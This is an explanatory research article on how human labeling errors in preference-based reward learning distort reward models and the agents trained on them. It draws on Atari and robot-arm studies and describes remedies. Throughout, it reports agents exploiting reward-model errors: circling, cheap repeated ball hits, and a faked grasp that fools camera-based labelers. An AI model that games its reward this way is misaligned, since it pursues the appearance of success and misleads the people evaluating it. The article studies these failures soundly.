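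Clips that show only one of the two events would solve this if people judged them correctly. But suppose the swing is so striking that 60% of people prefer a clip with only the swing to one with only the placing. The best fit then gives about 1.3 to placing the cup and 1.7 to the swing. If the swing also comes last, recency weighting could increase its share further.

Ibarz and colleagues report that people labeling the Atari games Pong and Breakout gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

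Longer clips make the problem harder, but Knox and colleagues suspect a trade-off, because longer clips also show more combinations of events, which help to separate one event from another. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. They fitted a function that scores each step, using 500 labels that a program gave to clips of 64 steps. Policies trained on the scores of single steps succeeded 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 78% for policies trained on the same function's totals for whole clips. The totals were evidently more reliable than the individual scores, even though no human labeling mistakes were involved.

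### What held-out accuracy misses

Researchers usually check a reward model on labeled pairs of clips that they held out of training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives a higher return to the clip the labeler chose. This check detects a model that has merely memorized its training labels, but it can't detect a bias that the training and held-out labels share.

Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 held-out pairs, the camera angle makes a failed grasp look successful, and labelers choose the failed grasp 90% of the time. On the other 900 pairs, they are right 95% of the time.

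| Reward model | Agreement with held-out labels | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned to reward the illusion | 94.5% | 90% |
| Ranks every pair correctly | 86.5% | 100% |

A researcher who chose the model with the higher held-out accuracy would choose the biased one.

High accuracy on held-out clips can be misleading even when all the labels are correct, because those clips usually show the same kinds of behaviour as the training clips. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward models on 52,326 error-free comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. Accuracy on new comparisons was between 93% and 98%. But the reaching model predicted an average return of 45.0 for an agent that spun its arm rapidly and 3.4 for an agent that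 had learned from the true reward. Their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6. Fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training clips, which contained hardly any spinning to show that the movement did not cause the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion.

Low accuracy can be misleading too. If 10% of held-out labels are flipped at random, a perfect model scores only 90%. In the racing game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' reward model had a loss more than four times the lowest possible, but its rewards still followed the game score closely. Most of its errors were on pairs that differed by about a point, and it had learned to penalize crashes.

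### Checks that can reveal a biased reward

A second camera angle can reveal a shared misperception, especially if researchers report the reward model's accuracy separately for each kind of pair. In the grasping example, the biased model would judge 90% of all pairs correctly but get all 100 misleading pairs wrong.

If researchers suspect that an event is earning reward, they can compare clips that differ only in that event. Adding a swing to a clip of a robot placing a cup shouldn't change its return. Saliency maps, which show how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly, can suggest what to test. Tien and colleagues' maps showed that the learned reward for the reaching task rose with joint speed, although the true reward didn't depend on it.

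When a task score exists, researchers can plot it against the learned reward. If the two agree apart from their scale and zero point, the points lie on a straight line. Ibarz and colleagues made these plots for stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. For models trained on human labels, the points clearly did not lie on a straight line in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Qbert, the model missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the score well over 1,000 steps. A mismatch may also mean that people wanted something different from what the score rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which do not lower the game score.

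The results of all these checks depend on which clips are used. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards using EPIC. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from error-free labels on behaviour like that in the training clips, but further from it on the behaviour that agents produced when they trained on the learned rewards. Researchers therefore need to include in the checks behaviour that is rare or absent in the training clips, such as an arm spinning at full speed.

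## How do reward errors grow when an agent is trained on them?

A reward model that ranks almost every pair of clips correctly can still produce a bad agent. Labelers compare clips of a second or two, but an agent acts for thousands of steps and can repeat any behavior the model scores too highly. The agent also reaches situations that no labeler has seen, and training steers it toward those where the predicted reward is too high.

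### Small errors add up

Suppose a reward model correctly gives an agent 10 for finishing a task, which ends the episode, but also mistakenly gives it 0.02 per step for driving in a small circle. If the agent never finishes, the episode lasts 1,000 steps, so circling earns 20, which is more than it would get for finishing.

| Length | Reward for finishing | Reward for circling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps (one clip) | 10 | 1 |
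| 500 steps | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 steps | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 steps | 10 | 200 |

The problem barely shows up in comparisons of clips. In 50-step clips, the model correctly predicts that people will almost always prefer finishing to circling. Its only mistake is to predict that 73% will prefer circling to standing still, when people have no preference between them. If people call such a pair equal, the loss on that pair is 0.81 instead of the minimum of 0.69. If one labeled pair in 100 is like this, the average loss rises by about 0.001, which is too little to notice.

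A reward model gives the same situation the same reward every time, so an agent that goes round in a circle collects the same error on every lap. If the errors were instead independent from step to step, they would mostly cancel out. A thousand random errors of 0.02 in either direction typically add up to about 0.6.

Discounting limits the total reward from circling, but it also shrinks distant genuine rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever at 0.02 per step is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99), or 2. A reward of 10 that is 160 steps away is also worth about 2. The agent will therefore finish the task only if it starts within about 160 steps of that reward, and will otherwise drive in circles.

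Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on comparisons in the submarine game Seaquest. They added a small penalty for the end of a game, but the agent could earn more reward by staying underwater longer to shoot enemies than by learning to resurface. The labels also failed to capture how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting. The agent scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained directly on the game score. However, the second agent received a reward at every step, while the labels covered less than 1% of the first agent's experience.

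### Training selects overestimates

An agent doesn't sample behaviour at random. It looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted return, which is often one that the model has overestimated. Suppose several behaviours are equally good, and the model's estimate of each return has an independent error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The more behaviours the agent can choose from, the more the model overestimates the one it picks:

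| Behaviours to choose from | Average overestimate of the chosen behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

If we add one behaviour that really is better by 2 to a set of 100, the agent will choose it only about a third of the time. Training for longer or with a better algorithm can make this worse, because the agent searches more behaviours.

The errors also tend to be larger where there are no labels. Ibarz and colleagues' labelers saw at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps each agent took, and the agent's behaviour kept changing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, describes this as a distribution shift, because the trained policy's behaviour differs from the behaviour the reward model learned from. A reward model's accurate predictions on its training data therefore don't guarantee that the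 policy will behave well.

### What happens when labels stop early?

Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it. The labels came from an oracle, so they contained no human error. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of movements.

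The researchers' explanation is that the agent encountered different situations as it learned, so the early labels taught the reward model only part of the true reward. An agent new to Pong mostly misses the ball, so its clips probably show many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model trained on those clips can learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good. The agent can then maximize its reward by returning the ball forever without scoring.

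For each game, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run, after it had received labels throughout training, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply as the new agent found loopholes in the reward model, while the game score collapsed.

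This suggests that a reward model can be good enough for the agent that helped produce it but not for another. The labels covered the first agent's path through the game, including mistakes it later stopped making. The second agent took a different path and encountered different errors in the reward model, and no new labels corrected them.

### Human labels in nine Atari games

The 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI is one of the most detailed early accounts of how human labels affect trained agents. It used nine Atari games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Qbert and Seaquest. The agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, which would take a person about nine hours to provide.

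Most runs used an oracle labeler, but some used labels from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Human labels produced a better agent than oracle labels only in Beamrider. In most games the results were similar, and in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong the agents trained on human labels did clearly worse. Each combination of game and schedule had only one run with human labels, so small differences are weak evidence.

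To find out how much of the gap came from random error, they made the oracle mislabel pairs at various rates. At 5% to 10%, the range they observed in people, the mistakes did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

Montezuma's Revenge is unusual because the player rarely earns points, so most pairs of clips contain no reward and count as ties. Suppose 95% of 6,800 pairs are ties, leaving 340 pairs with a real difference. If a labeler mistakenly picks a winner in 5% of the ties, that adds 323 false preferences, almost as many as the real ones. The direction of these errors may be random, but there are few correct labels to offset them when the reward model is trained.

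In Private Eye, where rewards are also scarce, an agent trained on comparisons did much worse than one that only imitated the expert, even with oracle labels, unless the researchers also added automatic labels ranking the expert's clips above the agent's.

Besides random mistakes, labeler preferences that seemed reasonable within a single clip caused problems when the agent was trained on them. Human labelers penalized deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which made the agent passive, since a character who never moves into danger avoids the penalty on every step but never reaches the next room. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers favored hitting the ball, which made sense within a clip because a player who misses can't win the point. That preference became harmful when the agent could make one easy hit after another.

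Labelers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, perhaps hoping to encourage exploration. These preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, unproductive behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that people prefer clips in which a character walks toward a door, and the reward model gives 0.1 for each step toward it and nothing for each step away. Walking four steps toward the door and four steps back earns 0.4. Repeating this for 1,000 steps earns 50, while walking to a door 20 steps away earns only 2. If the model subtracted 0.1 for each step away, the round trip would earn nothing, which would remove the incentive to repeat it.

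The labels in this example are correct under Knox's regret model, because walking toward the door improves the character's prospects. The error comes from treating a judgment about progress as a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly.

### Five imperfect simulated labelers

Lee and colleagues built simulated labelers with different flaws for their 2021 benchmark, B-Pref. They call these labelers teachers:

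| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the true returns |
| Mistake | Chooses the clip with the higher return, then reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold, and otherwise chooses the higher |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise chooses the higher |
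| Myopic | Chooses the clip with the higher recency-weighted return, with γ = 0.9 |

The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves:

threshold = 0.1 × (clip length / episode length) × agent's current average return

For example, if an agent earns an average of 200 over a 1,000-step episode, it earns about 10 in a typical 50-step clip, and the threshold is 1. Equal then labels returns of 10 and 10.5 a tie. Once the agent earns 800 per episode, the threshold is 4.

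Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on a two-legged walker, a four-legged walking robot called Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method and learns only from the agent's recent experience. PEBBLE also reuses old experience, and recalculates the rewards for it whenever the reward model changes so that the agent doesn't learn from outdated ones. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc.

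Lee and colleagues presented these results as graphs. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, reran both algorithms with the same teachers, added a running cheetah task and published the numbers. The table gives their results with 500 labels. As in their crowd study, 1 means as good as an agent trained on the task score. Each number is an average over ten runs.

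| Teacher | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, PrefPPO | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Cheetah, PrefPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Stoc | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mistake | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Skip | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Equal | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Myopic | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On the walker task, reversing 10% of the labels reduced performance by about an eighth with PrefPPO and a sixth with PEBBLE. The PEBBLE results varied a lot between runs, so the PrefPPO difference is more reliable. On the cheetah task, the same error rate made almost no difference.

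More labels helped make up for mistakes, but many were needed. On the walker, PEBBLE scored 0.76 with 1,000 labels from Mistake, about the same as with 500 from the oracle. PrefPPO scored 0.92 with 1,000 labels from Mistake and 0.93 with 200 from the oracle. In theory, if 10% of labels are flipped at random, closely matched clips should require only about 1.6 times as many labels. Some of this difference may be noise, but it suggests that a trained agent can be more sensitive to random errors than in this calculation.

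Recency weighting did less harm than one might expect from γ = 0.9. One likely reason is that walking and running are repetitive. A figure that walks well throughout a clip also walks well in the last ten steps, so Myopic will usually choose the same clip as the oracle. A task with a single important event early in the clip, such as dropping a cup, would be a harder test.

A reward model fitted to a limited number of clips will have errors even if every label is correct. With 10,000 oracle labels, PEBBLE scored only 0.28 on a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole.

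### Why did Equal and Skip beat perfect labels?

Lee and colleagues found that the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the oracle on Quadruped. This seems odd, because both give the reward model less information about which clip is better.

The likely explanation for Equal is that a tie carries information about the size of the difference. The oracle gives the same label to a pair of clips with returns of 10 and 10.01 as to a pair with returns of 10 and 20. When the model predicts equal returns for two clips, any label that picks a winner pushes those predictions apart equally strongly, however small the true difference. The model may therefore learn to reward irrelevant details that happen to distinguish two nearly identical clips. A tie label instead trains the model to keep their predicted returns close together.

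Another of Lee and colleagues' experiments on Quadruped supports this. When they chose pairs that the reward model was uncertain about, Equal labelled more of them as ties than with other selection methods, but the agents did better. Ties on uncertain pairs evidently helped more than clear preferences on pairs the model could already rank.

In Metcalf and colleagues' results, Equal has the same advantage on the walker with PEBBLE and on the cheetah with PrefPPO, but not in the other two columns. This fits their crowd study, in which people could also call two bad clips equal and gave more useful early labels than the oracle.

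Skip needs a different explanation because it discards pairs in which both clips are much worse than the agent's current average, instead of marking pairs as close. This may keep the reward model from learning fine distinctions between ways of failing, such as which of two fallen robots is waving its legs faster. But these distinctions sometimes matter. On the cheetah, PEBBLE scored 0.71 with Skip and 0.86 with the oracle, perhaps because even bad running clips contain useful information about speed.

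The advantage of Equal also depends on unrealistic access to the exact returns, which ensures that it never calls a tie when the difference is large. A person who calls a tie because they missed a collision would teach the reward model that collisions don't matter.

### What the simulated errors leave out

B-Pref's simulated teachers all judge clips by the task score, so the benchmark leaves out errors that people make when they misread a video, have a different idea of the task or consider what will happen after the clip. Each teacher has only one flaw, although Lee and colleagues point out that researchers could combine them. The tasks also give frequent rewards, so the benchmark doesn't test the sparse rewards that made Montezuma's Revenge so sensitive to mistakes.

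The kind of error can matter much more than these experiments suggest. When Li and colleagues reversed labels for a running cheetah at random, raising the error rate from 30% to 40% lowered the agent's score from 473 to 309. When they concentrated the same number of errors on pairs of similar clips for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, the score fell from 295 to 0.04.

Real labelers' errors may be more or less harmful than random ones. In Li and colleagues' pole-balancing test, the small vision-language model's errors did less harm than random errors would have. A medium-sized model mislabeled only 7% of pairs, but the agent trained on its labels scored −158, compared with −22 for random errors at the same rate. The medium-sized model's results come from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

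### What does the theory guarantee?

The standard way to fit a reward model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the rewards that make the observed labels most probable and is equivalent to minimizing the cross-entropy loss. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They proved that the estimated reward gets closer to the true one as the number of labels grows, but only when we measure the error on the kinds of comparisons in the data. An agent that picks the behaviour with the highest estimated reward can still do badly. In one of their examples, with only four actions, the agent's expected loss is at least 0.1 however many labels there are.

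Suppose three behaviours have true returns of 0.5 (A), 0 (B) and −1 (C). People compare A with B 10,000 times but C with B only once. There is a 27% chance that this single label favours C. If it does, maximum likelihood makes C's estimated return as high as the fitting procedure allows, and the agent chooses C, whose true return is 1.5 lower than A's. The expected loss is 0.27 × 1.5, or about 0.4, and more comparisons of A and B won't reduce it.

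Zhu and colleagues' solution is pessimism. They work out the range of rewards that is consistent with the labels and judge each policy by the lowest value in that range. One label leaves a wide range for C, so its lowest value is very low and the agent chooses A. They prove that, with a chance of at least 1 − δ, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most about

constant × √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n] × coverage term

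Here n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. Halving the loss takes about four times as many labels. The coverage term is small only if the labeled comparisons contain plenty of evidence about what the best policy does, so the guarantee requires good coverage of the best behaviour but not of every behaviour. A pessimistic agent would have avoided C even if it had been the best of the three.

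A similar result has been proved for comparisons of whole trajectories that start in the same situation. Exact pessimism is hard to calculate with a neural network, but researchers can approximate it by penalizing a policy for moving too far from the behaviour in the data.

Low error on labeled data doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on the reward model will behave well. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of labeled steps and too high by 1 on the rest. Its average error is 0.001 per step. But if the agent can stay in the situations that make up the other 0.1%, it will collect a false reward of 1,000 in 1,000 steps. Large errors, however, can be harmless. A model that gives falling over a penalty of 5 instead of 50 may produce the same policy, as long as the agent has no reason to fall.

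For this reason, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a fitted reward by the true reward that the resulting policy earns rather than by the fitted reward's prediction error. How quickly the policy improves with more data depends partly on the shape of the true reward near its maximum.

Accuracy can also fail to predict how quickly an agent learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training a language model is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same reward to everything the initial policy produces. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still have this problem, because accuracy depends on the order of the rewards and not on their spread. The best reward model may also depend on the initial policy.

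Theory about wrong labels is less developed. Mandal and Kamalaruban (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a fixed, partly corrupted dataset. They estimate a range of possible rewards, choose a pessimistic policy, and prove that it is close to the best one under various assumptions about coverage. However, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes convergence proofs for learning from noisy preferences as an open challenge.

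Pessimism also gives little protection against a bias that most labelers share. It penalizes behaviour that has few labels, but behaviour that fools labelers with an optical illusion may have thousands. The range of plausible rewards for that behaviour will then be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

### Do fresh labels repair the errors?

The main reply to these worries is that researchers can keep updating the reward model during training. If an agent starts driving in circles, labelers will see this in its new clips and rate them poorly, and the reward for circling will fall. The new ratings correct the errors that the agent exploits most, because those errors produce the behaviour that labelers see most.

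In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the reward model only when they froze it. When labeling continued, the agent's score sometimes dropped while its predicted reward rose, especially if the labels were noisy, but the score recovered. Christiano and colleagues also concluded from the Pong volleys that researchers should collect labels throughout training.

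Without discounting, the number of labels needed to correct a false reward grows with the square of the episode length. To keep 1,000 steps of circling from beating a reward of 10, the false reward must be below 0.01 per step, or 0.5 in a 50-step clip. If people have no preference between circling and standing still but must choose one, about 64 choices are usually enough to estimate the difference in reward that precisely. In an episode of 10,000 steps, the limit falls to 0.05 per clip, and the number of choices needed rises to about 6,400.

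Labels also have to arrive at the right time. Ibarz and colleagues reduced the labeling rate over the course of training to about an eleventh of its initial value. People labeled new clips about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps in between. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their contractors' uneven work rates left too many labels concentrated on a narrow range of situations. In Metcalf's crowd study, the gap between agents trained on human and oracle labels developed mainly after the labels had stopped.

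Researchers can sometimes adapt the reward model without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically refits a language model's reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons of answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results for summaries and chatbots, but reweighting can't help with behaviour that is missing from the old comparisons.

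Fresh labels bring the reward model closer to the labelers' judgments but don't correct those judgments where they differ from what the researchers want. They would not have helped with OpenAI's grasping robot, for example.

An agent can exploit an illusion like that one even if labelers don't prefer it to the real thing. Suppose a real grasp takes 40 steps, placing the hand in front of the object takes 10, and the two look identical on camera. Labelers prefer both to an empty hand and are evenly split between them, so the reward model gives 1 for every step in which the robot seems to be holding the object. In a 100-step episode, a real grasp earns 60 and a fake one earns 90. The agent will learn the fake grasp because it is quicker, and labelers will still be evenly split when they compare the two again.

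In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human labelers, the rewards for Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong didn't match the game scores, even though people kept labeling new clips throughout training. The labelers saw the agents doing what they had been rewarding, which was hitting easy balls and avoiding danger.

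## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

Changing what labelers see can fix a mistake they all share, even when collecting more labels could not. For example, adding thick white lines to the scene corrected the illusion that the robot was grasping the object. Remedies applied later in a project mostly reduce random error, and researchers have tested many of them mainly on simulated labelers.

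### Helping people see what differs

For *FARPLS*, 12 people each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans, then explained their choices while watching recordings of their sessions. Their criteria shifted during the comparisons. One man penalized collisions because he thought the arm couldn't pick up a can it had knocked over, then saw it do so and changed how much collisions mattered. People also missed details, some of which a video can't show, such as how hard the arm pressed on a can. Every pair showed the same simple task, so people got tired, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

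The researchers built a labeling system to deal with these problems. Buttons let labelers replay key moments, such as a collision or the release of a can. Charts show how an unusual feature of a clip, such as a long path, compares with the rest of the dataset. The system starts with very different clips so that labelers can settle on criteria early. About every ten pairs, it repeats an earlier pair. Labelers who give the same answer get praise, and those who don't get a suggestion to take a break.

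Half of the 42 people in the trial used this system, and the other half used plain side-by-side videos. Those using the system gave the same answer to repeated pairs 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those using plain videos (p = 0.005). Labeling took longer with the system, averaging 1,877 seconds instead of 1,350, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12.

If each answer has a fixed chance of contradicting the person's real preference, a consistency of 79% implies an error rate of about 12%, and 89% implies about 6%. For closely matched clips, the lower error rate reduces the number of labels needed by about 26%. But each label takes 39% longer, so the total labeling time hardly changes. The system would be clearly worth using if it also corrected mistakes that people repeat, such as overlooking the same collision twice, but those mistakes don't show up when pairs are repeated.

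Another limit is that the researchers tested all the new features together and didn't train a reward model on the labels. The charts may also have influenced what people valued. With plain videos, 18 of 21 people ignored the arm's power use and 14 ignored contact force. Showing these features gives people information they lacked, but also suggests that the features should matter.

People's own confidence was a poor guide to any of this. It did not differ significantly between the groups, although their consistency did.

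### Why can an "optimal" question be impossible to answer?

Labelers make fewer mistakes when the program shows them pairs they can tell apart, but some methods of choosing pairs favor those they can't. One is volume removal, which ranks pairs of identical clips highest when people must choose between them. The program keeps a set of candidate rewards, each with a weight. After every answer, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the answer. It then picks the pair whose answer should remove the most total weight.

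If the two clips are identical, either answer halves every candidate's weight, so the candidates' relative weights stay the same. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no other pair removes more weight on average. They note that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually returns a different pair.

Their alternative is to maximize information gain:

information gain = program's uncertainty about the answer − labeler's expected uncertainty

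Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. Entropy is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In the table, half of the candidate rewards favour clip A and half favour clip B, with equal strength, except when the clips are identical.

| Pair | Chance of A under each half of the candidates | Weight removed | Program's uncertainty | Labeler's uncertainty | Information gain |
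|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 50% and 50% | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Slightly different | 73% and 27% | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Clearly different | 95% and 5% | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |

Volume removal gives all three pairs the same score. Information gain is highest for the last pair, because the program can't predict the answer but the labeler can give it easily. Christiano and colleagues' method of choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree also avoids identical clips, since every model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred.

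Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people in driving and throwing simulations, and on 12 people watching a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features they cared about, to help them answer consistently. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, and rated how easy each choice was. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). With these questions, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the clips apart, and this difference was significant for driving and throwing.

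At the end, the researchers showed people the best behaviour under each learned reward. For driving and throwing, people significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. The team left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because computing its best behaviour would have taken too long. The Fetch results therefore show that the questions were easier, but not that the robot learned a better reward.

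Researchers can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If they assign a cost to each question, the program should stop when no question is expected to provide enough information to justify its cost. Bıyık and colleagues tested this rule only in simulation.

The calculation depends on having a good model of the labeler. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair is easy to compare if the returns are far apart. But when a robot's hand hides an object, the calculation may rate a pair as easy even though the labeler can't see what happened.

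### Learning which pairs people can distinguish

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses skipped answers to predict which new pairs will be clear. It trains a network to turn each clip into a point. Training moves two points apart if a labeler could choose between the clips and closer together if the labeler skipped the pair. It also groups the points for preferred clips in one region and those for rejected clips in another. *CLARIFY* then favours new pairs whose points are separated by distances that have usually led to clear answers, and from those it picks the pairs on which its reward models' predictions differ most.

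They tested the method on a two-legged walking task, with people answering the questions, and compared it with OPRL, which chooses pairs by disagreement alone. Each method had three runs of 100 questions. The table gives averages per run. The numbers of matching and conflicting answers are calculated from the team's reported accuracy rates.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a clear answer | 63 | 53 |
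| Answers that match the task score | 55 | 36 |
| Answers that conflict with it | 8 | 18 |
| Trained agent's score | 421 | 266 |

Three runs is a small number, and neither agent came close to the 830 achieved by an agent trained on the task score. Still, this is better evidence than consistency alone, because it shows how agents trained on the human labels performed.

Choosing only the clearest pairs can reduce task success. When Mu and colleagues took only the pairs with the highest predicted clarity, success with simulated labels fell from 78% to 61% on a dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on a sweeping task. They suspect that the selected pairs were too similar. Metcalf and colleagues' high-agreement pairs, which did worse than random ones on two of three tasks, may have had the same problem.

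*S-EPOA* (2024) takes a related approach. It learns a set of skills (distinct ways of behaving) and estimates the return of each. It then chooses pairs that the reward model is uncertain about and whose clips come from skills with different estimated returns. This should reduce errors on near-ties, but faking a grasp and really grasping could also count as clearly different skills, and neither method would stop people from choosing the fake.

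### Getting more than one label from an answer

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of questions by assuming that preferences are transitive. In its sequential method, people compare each new clip with the previous one. If they prefer A to B and B to C, the program adds a label for A over C without asking. In the root method, people compare each new clip with the best one so far. If people answer perfectly, each question yields on average about 1.4 labels with the sequential method and nearly 2 with the root method.

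The team tested the methods with 35 people on a simulated running task. Five trained a reward model from scratch with 200 answers, and 30 adjusted an existing model with 20 answers. When people started from scratch, agents earned 48% more reward with the root method than with ordinary pairs, and 39% more with the sequential method. Participants also preferred the new methods, rating their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5 for the root method, 3.0 for the sequential method and 2.2 for ordinary pairs. They liked comparing each clip with a familiar favourite.

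But one mistake can now produce several wrong labels. Suppose the current favourite has beaten nine clips, directly or by inference, and then loses to a poor clip because the labeler presses the wrong key. The program infers that the poor clip beats the other nine too. If the poor clip is really the worst of the eleven, all ten of these labels are wrong.

Random errors also make inferred labels less reliable than direct ones. If people compare three clips in a chain and make mistakes 10% of the time, about 16% of the inferred labels will be wrong. The methods also hide real cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the program infers from the first two answers that they prefer A to C, and never asks. Hwang and colleagues evidently gained more from the extra labels than they lost to such errors, but their scratch test had only five people.

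### Five votes on 200 pairs or one vote on 1,000?

Suppose a project can afford 1,000 answers. The researchers can ask five people about each of 200 pairs and use the majority vote, or ask one person about each of 1,000 pairs. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. Voting would then give the researchers about 188 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, while single answers would give them about 800 correct and 200 wrong.

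The single answers are more useful despite their errors. By the earlier formula for closely matched clips, n labels with error rate ε are about as useful as n(1 − 2ε)² error-free labels.

| Chance that one answer is wrong | Chance that a majority of five is wrong | Worth of 200 majority labels | Worth of 1,000 single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 193 | 640 |
| 20% | 5.8% | 156 | 360 |
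| 40% | 32% | 27 | 40 |

The single answers also cover five times as many pairs, so they leave fewer kinds of behaviour unlabeled. Voting makes more sense if new clips are expensive or the training method is sensitive to wrong labels. If researchers do collect five votes, they should record the full split rather than only the majority, since a vote of 3 to 2 suggests a smaller difference than a vote of 5 to 0.

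Without any repeats, the researchers can't measure how reliable the labels are. They could collect answers on 800 different pairs, give 100 of those pairs to a second person, and show another 100 to the same person again. If about 80% of the answers match, each check would estimate the agreement rate to within about 8 percentage points. Comparing the rates would help show whether people are careless or have different standards.

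### Giving reliable labelers more weight

Majority voting gives careful and careless labelers equal weight. Suppose one labeler is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than using the careful labeler alone.

If the labelers make mistakes independently, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the labeler is right. The careful labeler gets a weight of log 9, or 2.2, and the others get 0.4 each. The careful labeler therefore outvotes the other two, but would lose to six labelers like them if all six voted the other way.

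It is hard to tell which labelers are careful. Showing people the same pair more than once can identify those who answer carelessly, but someone who always misreads the video the same way will look reliable. Checking labelers against the majority has a worse flaw, because it penalizes the one labeler who notices that a grasp is fake. Pairs with known answers avoid both problems if the researchers get those answers from a better source than the labelers' video, such as a sensor on the robot's hand.

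### Training people to follow the formula

A reward model can also go wrong because people judge clips by a different rule from the one in its formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the formula and tried to change how people judge clips. All participants first learned the rewards in a delivery game. The researchers then tried to get them to judge clips by either return or regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour.

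In one experiment, people saw each clip's return or regret, which is impossible in a real project because the reward is unknown. In others, people were taught to calculate return or regret, or only the question they were asked was changed. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage judgments by return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage judgments by regret.

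| Intervention | Intended rule | People (intervention / comparison group) | Did answers fit the rule better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
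| Training, then a different game | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
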